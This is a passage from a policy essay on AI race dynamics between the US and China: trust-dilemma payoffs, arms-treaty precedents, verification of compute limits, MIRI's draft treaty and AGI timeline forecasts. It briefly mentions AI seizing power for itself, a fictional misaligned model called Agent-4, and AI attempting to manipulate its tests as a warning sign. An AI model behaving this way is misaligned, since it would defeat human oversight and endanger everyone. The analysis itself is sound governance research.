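Katzke and Futerman don't calculate this threshold, but they argue that it should be low because mutual restraint is much better than a race. They conclude that an agreement could work even with far from perfect inspections.

Katzke and Futerman's explanation of the threshold is incomplete. In a trust dilemma, it equals *L*/(*L* + *G*), where *L* is what a country loses by holding back when its rival races, and *G* is what it loses by racing when its rival holds back. They set *L* at 1 and *G* at 8. If racing alone were worth 9.9 instead of 2, mutual restraint would still be nine points better than a mutual race, but *G* would be only 0.1 and the threshold would be 91%. If racing alone were worth 11, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would make restraint the better choice. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how good it would be to race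 alone and win, which they assume would be almost as bad as a race between two countries.

One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples gives a much higher threshold. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. They agree that a government concerned only with national survival would go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too, because in this example a safe American victory is as good as mutual restraint.

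Invented numbers can illustrate what happens when a government doubts the risk or expects to win safely. Suppose war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home are equally likely to ruin a project, and a country must avoid all three. A safe victory is worth 1, a world where nobody races is worth 0.8, and a disaster or a rival's victory is worth 0. If both countries race, each has half the chance of a safe victory that it would have if it raced alone.

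| Chance that each danger ruins the project | Chance of a safe victory when racing alone | Trust in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 73% | 84% |
| 20% | 51% | 47% |
| 30% | 34% | 27% |

Where trust can keep two countries from racing, they would need less of it if a race made each danger greater, as Katzke and Futerman expect. But a government that puts each danger at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it will race whatever the other country does, and this can lead the other to race too. If China puts each danger at 5% and the United States puts each at 20%, China will race. The United States would then do better to race as well, because it would have about a 26% chance of a safe victory instead of none.

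States therefore face a trust dilemma only if both governments see the danger and each believes that the other sees it. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are well informed because supporters of racing make the same assumption. But a government can be well informed about what superintelligence could do to its enemies and still be too optimistic about controlling it. Katzke and Futerman accept that the main challenge is establishing a shared understanding of the dangers.

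These thresholds would be the same for superintelligence due in 2045 as for superintelligence due in 2027 if the dangers were the same. A longer timeline might even make restraint harder to justify. If ten more years of research cut each danger from 20% to 10%, racing would be safer, so a country would have to be 84% sure that its rival would also hold back, instead of 47%. The extra years would make restraint easier to justify only if they also gave the two countries more reason to trust each other.

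### Why alignment might not be enough

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it will give its owner a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets it, and that a rival is racing or will race. They write that many people would care less about developing AGI if it were far away. A short timeline makes it urgent to decide whether to race, but on their account it does not settle that decision.

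They grant all four at first but still object, because a race would increase several dangers at once. AI might take power for itself, or a malicious group might use obedient AI to take it. A rival might start a war to prevent this. Repeated disruptions might cause society to collapse, or people might gradually hand over so much work and authority to AI that they could no longer take it back.

Alignment research directly removes only the danger that AI will take power for itself. If each of the five dangers independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be about 23%, and a perfect solution to alignment would reduce it only to about 19%. The dangers are probably not independent, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against an AI takeover could make misuse more likely, since AI that reliably obeys people will also obey those with bad intentions.

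Supporters of racing can reply that slowing AI would also slow alignment, because safety researchers need advanced models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be partly true of technical research. But better models do little to speed up legislation, public debate or a settlement between the United States and China, and a fast takeoff would leave less time for all of them.

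Many safety methods also depend on the developer being able to stop. Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but this helps little if competition keeps the company from delaying its release. In the story of Agent-4, for example, OpenBrain's tests find the problem in time, but in the race ending the company carries on because DeepCent is close behind. A race can therefore make safety research less useful even if the amount of research stays the same.

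Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A country might need to be many steps ahead, and its rivals could prevent that by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. An intelligence explosion might produce a large enough lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

They show how each part of their argument changes the payoffs to one country:

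| | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | No amount is enough |
| The winner may not gain a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Even certainty only makes the choices equal |
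| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the dangers | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

They write that racing stops being the dominant strategy once the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, but with their numbers for that case, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Holding back becomes the better choice against a rival that also holds back only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Most of that increase comes from international cooperation. They support this with Cold War precedents and a list of things rivals could do together, but they do not estimate how likely cooperation is. They are less sure about deterrence, because it could lead to war and because better algorithms and chips would eventually let countries do without large data centres.

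Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that only the order of the payoffs matters. The order is enough to show that a trust dilemma is possible, but the 33% threshold depends on the exact numbers. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the threshold is 11%, and neither pair can measure the real value.

### Does announcing a race start one?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no government can be certain that its rival will race whatever happens, partly because its own behaviour affects what the rival does. If the United States races because it believes China will, China may then race too, either to avoid being dominated or because it concludes that mutual restraint is no longer possible. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

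They argued in 2025 that a race to AGI had not yet started. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. They also cited the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good public evidence that China was racing to AGI.

Supporters of racing reply that a rival will notice AGI anyway. Aschenbrenner expected Chinese leaders to make an enormous effort once they realized how valuable AGI was, whatever American officials said in public. Similarly, in the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, hawks in the Communist Party persuade China's leader in mid-2026 that he can no longer ignore the race. He nationalizes AI research and starts to gather the country's chips and best researchers at a secure site beside a nuclear power station.

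This reply is plausible, since companies sell their best models to the public and large data centres are hard to hide. But a government could notice AGI without deciding to race. In a trust dilemma, a government that realizes how powerful AGI is will try to match what it thinks its rival is doing, so an American offer to stop could have a very different effect from an American race. In *AI 2027*, China's leader responds to a race that is already growing. Katzke and Futerman also assume that China will understand the value of superintelligence, and they treat this as a reason to expect China to accept restraint.

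The objection is stronger if timelines are long. Suppose China would start racing a year before AGI arrives even if the United States said nothing. An American announcement today would start the race six months early if AGI is 18 months away, but nine years early if AGI is ten years away, giving China those nine years to build chip factories and train researchers. So if timelines are long, even someone who wants the United States to win should hesitate to announce a race.

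### What the two camps disagree about

The harder alignment is, the longer a lead has to be. OpenBrain needs about three months in the slowdown ending. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years and would spend only part of it on safety. ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. A fairly small lead might be enough if the extra work takes three months, but no country could have a 20-year lead, so only an agreement would provide that much time. If AGI came later, this disagreement would narrow if researchers could do much of the work beforehand, but not if they need to study systems that do not yet exist.

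Nobody has settled how hard superintelligence will be to control. Tom Reed reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Irving expects superintelligence in two to three years and wants governments to slow the race now.

People also disagree about whether the winner of the race would control the AI it built. Aguirre writes in the subtitle of an essay, announced on the website of *Keep the Future Human*, that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, it hardly matters which country finishes first, but if the AI obeys its owners, it matters a great deal who they are. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the superintelligence, and the public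 knows very little about it. Someone confident about alignment could still reject a race that ended this way.

The rival's motives may be hardest to judge. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments mainly want to survive. A government that wanted to dominate others would value the present world less and would accept more danger to change it. If it valued a world without a race at 0.5, instead of the 0.8 in the earlier illustration, it would race even if it put each danger at 20%, because a 51% chance of a safe victory would be worth slightly more to it than restraint. Better evidence about the dangers might not change its mind, and a later arrival of AGI would help only if the government's aims or leaders changed.

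China has to make the same judgement about the United States. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei hoped military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese government that believed this was American policy would have little reason to trust an American offer of mutual restraint.

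## Whether an agreement could be reached in the time the forecasts leave

Two governments willing to stop would still have to agree on terms and on ways to check compliance. A natural objection is that they could not finish in time if AGI is three years away. Its strength depends on how long rivals take to negotiate and how long engineers take to build verification tools.

### How long arms agreements have taken

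Formal talks on well-known arms agreements have lasted anywhere from three months to nine years:

| | Subject | Talks began | Signed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Size of battle fleets | November 1921 | February 1922 | Under 3 months |
| Baruch Plan | International control of atomic energy | June 1946 | Never | Deadlock within 7 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests, except underground | October 1958 | August 1963 | 4 years 9 months |
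| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | August 1965 (first full draft) | July 1968 | 2 years 11 months |
| SALT I | Number of missile launchers | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2 years 6 months |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years |
| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | June 1982 | July 1991 | 9 years 1 month |

The six successful negotiations took a median of just under four years, though a list of famous treaties leaves out most of the failures. Bringing a treaty into force then took additional time, from two months for the test ban to more than three years for START I.

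The Baruch Plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of steps, not because they lacked time. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its atomic bombs before inspections began, and the United States wanted inspections first. Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build its own bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. His long forecast may have made the United States less willing to compromise.

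In the test-ban talks, the United States and Britain wanted to inspect Soviet territory for signs of underground explosions, but the Soviet Union would accept only a few visits a year. In July 1963 the three governments left underground tests out of the treaty and finished it in ten days. They could already detect other kinds of tests from outside each other's borders.

Similarly, the naval powers needed no new technology to verify an agreement in 1921, because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues note that the resulting treaty named the ships each country had to scrap. Its limits lasted until the end of 1936.

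The INF Treaty was delayed partly because Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983 and did not return for more than a year. But inspectors also needed new tools. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes their need for a device that could distinguish types of missiles by the neutrons they gave off.

These cases suggest that negotiators can finish quickly if leaders want a deal and can already check compliance. The United States and China would also need to decide who negotiates. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating the most advanced models.

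### What inspectors can check now

Verifying limits on AI mostly means keeping track of chips, because advanced training needs thousands of specialized ones and only a few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long it would take to design and introduce various methods:

| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
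| Inspectors visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | Available immediately |
| A register of chips, their owners and their locations | Less than 1 year |
| Software in existing chips that stops them unless a regulator renews a licence | 1 to 3 years |
| Locating chips by how quickly they answer signals | 2 to 4 years |
| A secure processor attached to each chip to check what it does | 2 to 5 years |

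They had low confidence in these figures, which assume as much political will as the United States had after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

The verification methods that are ready now rely mainly on people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, describe six largely independent ways to check large AI projects. Three of them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff. The other three use security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. A determined state could probably evade all three until engineers make substantial progress.

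Inspections are also intrusive, and governments may refuse them because data centres hold military and commercial secrets. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates visits to data centres as established but invasive. It rates a novel method, checking a chip's location by signal delay, as not invasive.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to protect those secrets. Equipment in a data centre would record a short code for each piece of data and each program that the chips used. The code does not reveal the data, but it lets the owner prove later that the data has not been changed. The owner would then submit the real data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and inspected. Software there would check the data against the codes and test whether the work had broken any rules, without showing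 either country the other's secrets. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

The estimates vary widely, mostly because some methods need new chips. Harack and colleagues thought engineers might design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months. For new features inside the chips, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites 18 months to four years of development and another four years for the chips to spread. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature.

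Some verification trials have begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and a test site at Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. But these trials cover a few racks, while the world has about 20 million advanced AI chips.

That total comes from Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). They expect that as dangerous AI needs less computing power, the search for hidden chips will fail first. Satellites reliably find data centres with the equivalent of at least about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Researchers at Epoch AI, who looked only for large sites, located the buildings that house 15% of the world's advanced chips. They traced more than three-quarters of the chips to an owner.

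Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. Satellites might not find projects that small. Extra years would give engineers better tools for detecting these projects, but the projects would also be harder to detect.

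### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, limits the number of calculations in a training run. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Developers would not need permission for training runs below 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and could watch it and order a pause. Larger runs would be illegal, as would more than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model. People could still use existing models. These limits are strict given that about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had passed 10^25 operations by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Aguirre's proposed cap is higher, at 10^27.

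Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would start with the clusters that could break the limit fastest:

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When authorities expect to register it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
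| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Second year |

The smallest clusters would miss the treaty's deadline, but they could do little in that time. The largest could exceed the limit within hours, so governments would need to know where these clusters were before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to know their locations already.

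A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would make the main decisions unanimously. A technical body would track chips, inspect sites and update the limits. To enforce the ban on dangerous research, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

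A country under suspicion would have five days to answer. Other countries could then impose sanctions, sabotage its AI projects or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. They could do the same to a country that had never signed. To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may not be enough, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

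Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. The United States and China would begin by issuing a joint declaration and tracking chips. They would then warn each other about large training runs, test inspection methods together and negotiate binding limits. Scher and colleagues give no dates for these stages.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with assumed numbers shows how much the forecast matters. Suppose that each year, if AGI has not yet arrived, it has the same chance of arriving. If the median forecast is *m* years, the chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*m*). An agreement that takes four years, close to the median for the treaties above, then comes before AGI with a probability of about 40% if the median is three years, 76% if it is ten and 87% if it is 20. The results for other negotiating times are:

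| Time to reach an agreement | Median of 3 years | Median of 10 years | Median of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (about as long as the naval treaty) | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 years | 63% | 87% | 93% |
| 4 years | 40% | 76% | 87% |
| 6 years (as for the INF Treaty) | 25% | 66% | 81% |
| 9 years (about as long as START I) | 13% | 54% | 73% |

A short AGI timeline makes it harder to reach an agreement in time, but far from impossible. It also makes reaching one quickly more valuable. Cutting the time needed from four years to two raises the chance of an agreement before AGI arrives by 23 percentage points if the median forecast for AGI is three years away, but by only six points if it is 20 years away.

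For the same reason, it helps to start work on verification before the talks succeed. If negotiators take four years and engineers then take five more, the agreement takes nine years and has a 13% chance of arriving in time on the shortest forecast. If they work at the same time, it takes five years and has a 31% chance.

The result also depends on the assumption of a constant yearly chance, because the forecast date matters more to someone who is confident about it. If the forecast is instead a bell curve centred on three years, with a standard deviation of one year, a four-year agreement has only a 16% chance of coming in time. If the curve is centred on ten years, with a standard deviation of three, the chance is 98%.

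The calculation leaves out the possibility that the talks fail, as they did over the Baruch Plan. If half of such talks fail, the chances of reaching in time an agreement that takes four years to negotiate drop to 20%, 38% and 44%. Moving the median forecast from ten years to 20 then adds only six percentage points, and a government would gain more by making the talks more likely to succeed.

It also assumes that talks start today, that progress in AI doesn't affect how long they take, and that both sides comply afterwards. AGI may not be the right deadline either. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research, which might happen before AGI. If takeoff is slow, though, governments could still prevent superintelligence with an agreement reached after AGI.

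### Starting with a crude agreement

Governments do not have to wait for ideal verification. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read, but not change, the companies' code, messages, work logs and records of computer use. They would also question staff and visit data centres. To prevent an intelligence explosion, for example, they could check whether the jobs using the most computing power were helping AI to improve itself.

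AI companies already keep most of these records, so Choussat and Khoja think inspections could begin quickly and support many years of delay while engineers develop better methods. This answers part of Harris and Harris's objection that the necessary technology was years away, but either government could still refuse to admit the inspectors.

The plan would expose valuable secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies are so easy to spy on that rivals can steal those secrets anyway. That is plausible, but open access would probably still help the country that is behind. If the agreement collapsed, that country could start almost level with the leader. A government that values its lead would see this as a serious drawback.

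Inspectors inside known companies would also miss a secret project elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for one by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips each country declares, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. The chipmakers' records would not show where smuggled chips went, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

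There is some precedent for agreeing on a limit before anyone can verify it well. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Both said they would respect the cap, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990, after they had tried out ways to measure explosions at each other's test sites. Meanwhile, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the cap but could not prove it. Neither country had much to gain from slightly exceeding the cap, so the treaty could survive this uncertainty. An AI agreement might not survive it if one hidden training run could allow one country to dominate the other.

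### Whether alarm would speed things up

Governments may negotiate much faster once they are frightened. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as evidence that great threats can produce quick cooperation, even between rivals. The test ban came less than ten months after the missile crisis, but negotiators had already worked on it for four years. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every country to act against the financing of terrorism, but this did not require a great power to give up a weapon.

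Alarm helps more if governments have done most of the work beforehand. Suppose an accident frightens both governments when the median forecast puts AGI two years away. If they need four years to reach an agreement, they have a 25% chance of finishing in time, under the same assumptions as before. If they already have a draft and tested inspection methods and need only one more year, they have a 71% chance.

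Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and on which work would slow or stop if those signs appeared. The signs might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate its tests. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than a permanent limit on the speed of progress, because the two governments need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid.

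### Why breakout becomes more tempting

Waiting until governments are alarmed is risky, because the events that frighten them may also show them how close they are to winning the race. This is Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout, which is strongest when a country that breaks the agreement has little work left to do to win.

Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project needs five years to succeed, it has a 0.2% chance of finishing before they find it. If it needs two years, the chance is 8%, and if it needs six months, 53%. A government that weighed only the benefit of winning against the harm of being punished would start the six-month project if the two were equal. It would start the two-year project only if the benefit were more than 11 times the harm.

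A government could also openly break the agreement by expelling the inspectors and using the chips in its monitored data centres. Based on the figures in MIRI's draft, 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^27 operations, a thousand times the legal limit, in about four months, and a million chips could do it in 12 days.

Scher and colleagues accept that breakout might be quick. If governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose the benefits of the AI they already use. They mention other safeguards their draft doesn't include, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or moving data centres to third countries. Even without these, other countries could watch and attack a few large facilities more easily than many scattered ones.

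Stopping well short of AGI would also make countries less tempted to break out of the agreement, even if AGI would otherwise have arrived in three years. Scher and colleagues warn that if countries stopped only after AI had begun to do most AI research, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones, which would require more invasive inspections.

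## 2025 to early 2026: longer forecasts and what they imply for policy

A later date for AGI seems to weaken the case for racing. From August 2024 to early 2026, several writers argued for later dates or pushed back their own forecasts. Their policy advice is some evidence of whether support for racing depends on the date.

### Objections to AGI by 2027

Kannegieter published his reply to *Situational Awareness* two months after it appeared. He thought Aschenbrenner had overrated GPT-4 by comparing it to a smart high-school student. GPT-4 got less than 10% of arithmetic problems right when the numbers had five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that tests reasoning beyond the training data, the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Kannegieter concluded that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning, and that making them larger would not fix this.

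He also expected two practical obstacles. One was a lack of training data, since the shortage of text that worried Aschenbrenner might arrive in about 2028 and experts leave much of what they know unwritten. The other was that models made things up. An automated researcher that did this even occasionally would build later work on its own errors, yet Aschenbrenner used the word "hallucination" only once in 165 pages.

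Later models overcame many of these limits, which weakened the technical objections. Kannegieter's policy argument holds up better because it depends only on AGI arriving later. He warned that leaders who expect a decisive contest within three years could justify almost anything, such as nationalizing the laboratories or shutting out foreign researchers. These measures might stifle the collaboration that would make AI safer. With ten more years, researchers could make progress on alignment and governments could build some trust.

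A ten-year delay would still have put AGI in 2037, well before most AI researchers expected it. Kannegieter cites a survey whose median date for automating AI research was about 2060. Such surveys are a weak guide, though. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Futures Model* that AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation.

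### How the authors of AI 2027 changed their dates

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction. In January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) tried to correct this. Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. When they published the scenario in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than doing the work of ordinary people.

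| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

These changes are small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and had fallen to about 2030 by the end of 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

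The longer forecasts of late 2025 also owed more to better modelling than to disappointing AI progress. The group's model starts from METR's measured trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, then adjusts for growth in computing power and staff and for AI's help with AI research. With Lifland's estimates, the new version put a superhuman AI coder about five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before it could fully automate coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues had unknowingly assumed that improvements in software never get harder to find. The other three years came in roughly equal parts from slower growth in computing power and staff, counting the computing power that experiments need, and other revised estimates.

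Newspapers reported that the apocalypse had been postponed, and the Irish Examiner gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues objected that several articles had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a different statistic from the new model. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. In one of Kokotajlo's 2026 forecasts, the most likely year for AGI was 2028 and the median was 2030. He gave AGI only a 27% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2050.

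The group's forecasts stopped lengthening in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months, not every five and a half as he had previously estimated. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the real pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's.

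The model also changed the group's view of takeoff. Its median takeoff was slower than in *AI 2027*, though Lifland still gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within a year of fully automated coding and a 60% chance of arriving within three. In the model, takeoff tends to be faster if AGI comes early, much as Davidson had found. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right, because the compute overhang that Altman had worried about would be larger if AGI came late, and takeoff could then be extremely fast.

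### Whether their advice changed

In December 2025 Kokotajlo still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later than the scenario had them. Despite the longer forecasts, his group continued to argue that governments should prepare for AGI to come soon.

Its clearest policy advice from this period was *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh that most of its employees tentatively supported. Marsh compares four plans. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow takeoff and check each other's compliance. In Plan B, which resembles Aschenbrenner's proposal, the American government builds a lead of at least a year and uses it for safety research. In Plans C and D, companies compete without much government involvement, and the leading company cares about alignment only in Plan C.

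Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the safest and also the least likely. He objects that nobody has a good way to end Plan B. The United States would have to impose its will on China, hand power to AI it might not control, or negotiate later, when a deal would be harder to verify. China might also attack first.

He therefore wants the US government to start preparing now for a narrow deal that would let each country inspect the other's large data centres. The government would register AI chips, and engineers would develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. With this equipment, companies could keep selling their existing services, which would make an agreement cheaper. He also proposes a joint congressional committee that could question the laboratories and see secret material.

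None of this became less urgent as the median forecasts moved into the 2030s. Marsh expects delay to make verification harder, because China is learning to make its own chips and there are more chips to track each year. People who think a race would be disastrous have reasons to want an early agreement even if AGI is ten years away. But a shift of two to four years is a weak test of whether policy advice depends on timelines. Someone who expects change to take several decades might give different advice.

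### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did. They argue that people will adopt it slowly in important work because it has to prove reliable and organizations must change how they operate, so a company can invent a remarkable system long before that system has transformative effects.

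"AI as Normal Technology" finds no straightforward reason for countries to race by neglecting safety. If a country lets hospitals or banks use unreliable AI, most of the resulting accidents happen at home. The essay compares this to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. Accidents and the fear of them turned the public against nuclear power in many countries. The essay adds that American talk of a race with China has been about developing models, and it reports no similar rush to adopt AI carelessly.

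This is a good answer to the claim that competition will force every country to abandon regulation, but it does little to answer Aschenbrenner, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI. He feared a rival with superior weapons, which would harm other countries rather than the rival itself. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him mainly because they doubt that such a large advantage could come quickly, and much less because of the comparison with nuclear power.

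Their main recommendation is resilience, or society's ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Governments would fund research on how people actually misuse AI, hire technical experts, require companies to report failures and strengthen existing defences against hackers and pandemics. They would also encourage adoption, partly so that defenders have good tools. For example, companies can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers exploit them.

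Narayanan and Kapoor reject what they call nonproliferation, which includes chip export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on releasing models for anyone to download. They think falling costs would make such rules harder to enforce, and relying on a few companies would leave everyone exposed if one of them failed. Their objections would apply at least as strongly to a long pause. In a 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* warns that governments that don't invest in resilience may end up with restrictions that cost more and work less well.

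They acknowledge that the main difficulty is a conflict between two kinds of defense. Defending against superintelligence might require governments to centralize control of AI, while defending against people who misuse ordinary AI might require spreading it widely. They still recommend releasing models openly, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course. This approach relies on progress being slow, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

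Longer timelines can also shift the competition from building AGI first to spreading AI through the economy. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants in a January 2026 panel warned against describing the competition as a simple race to AGI. American companies emphasized breakthroughs, but China's "AI Plus" strategy put more weight on using AI in existing industries. In August 2025, Selina Xu and Eric Schmidt, who had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* that spring, argued against a fixation on AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries differ greatly in how well they spread new technology through their economies, and that this has a large effect on their power. A government that accepts this still wants to compete with China, but it needs trained workers and reliable electricity more than it needs to finish a model six months early.

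In November 2025, three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the two groups agree that AI able to do virtually everything top humans can would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade, but they disagree about whether it will. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

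Even so, both groups wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. Both thought that companies should not give AI control of critical systems and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They did not agree on whether to restrict who can build advanced AI, the question that matters most for a race or a pause.

### What more time would change

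In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner (2025) observes that people once needed strong evidence to suggest that human-level AI might arrive before 2050. In 2016, one writer wrote 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% by 2036. By 2025, many people known for long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Toner recommends work on measuring AI, independent verification, international agreement on safety and technical expertise in government. She sees a "long" timeline as a reason to begin this work because all of it takes years.

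Ten or twenty years would be enough time to negotiate most of the arms treaties that governments have concluded. It would also give people time to find better ways to verify an agreement. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the example of American and Soviet plans to reduce their bomber fleets. Somebody eventually proposed sawing the aircraft in half and leaving them where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people find such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time.

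In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes how the United States could lose its lead over the same years. By 2035, American export controls might have pushed China into building a better chip industry than its rivals have. China might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips. An investment bubble might have burst and ruined today's leading companies. Ord presents these as possibilities and concludes that a lead in 2026 is weak evidence of who will be ahead nine years later.

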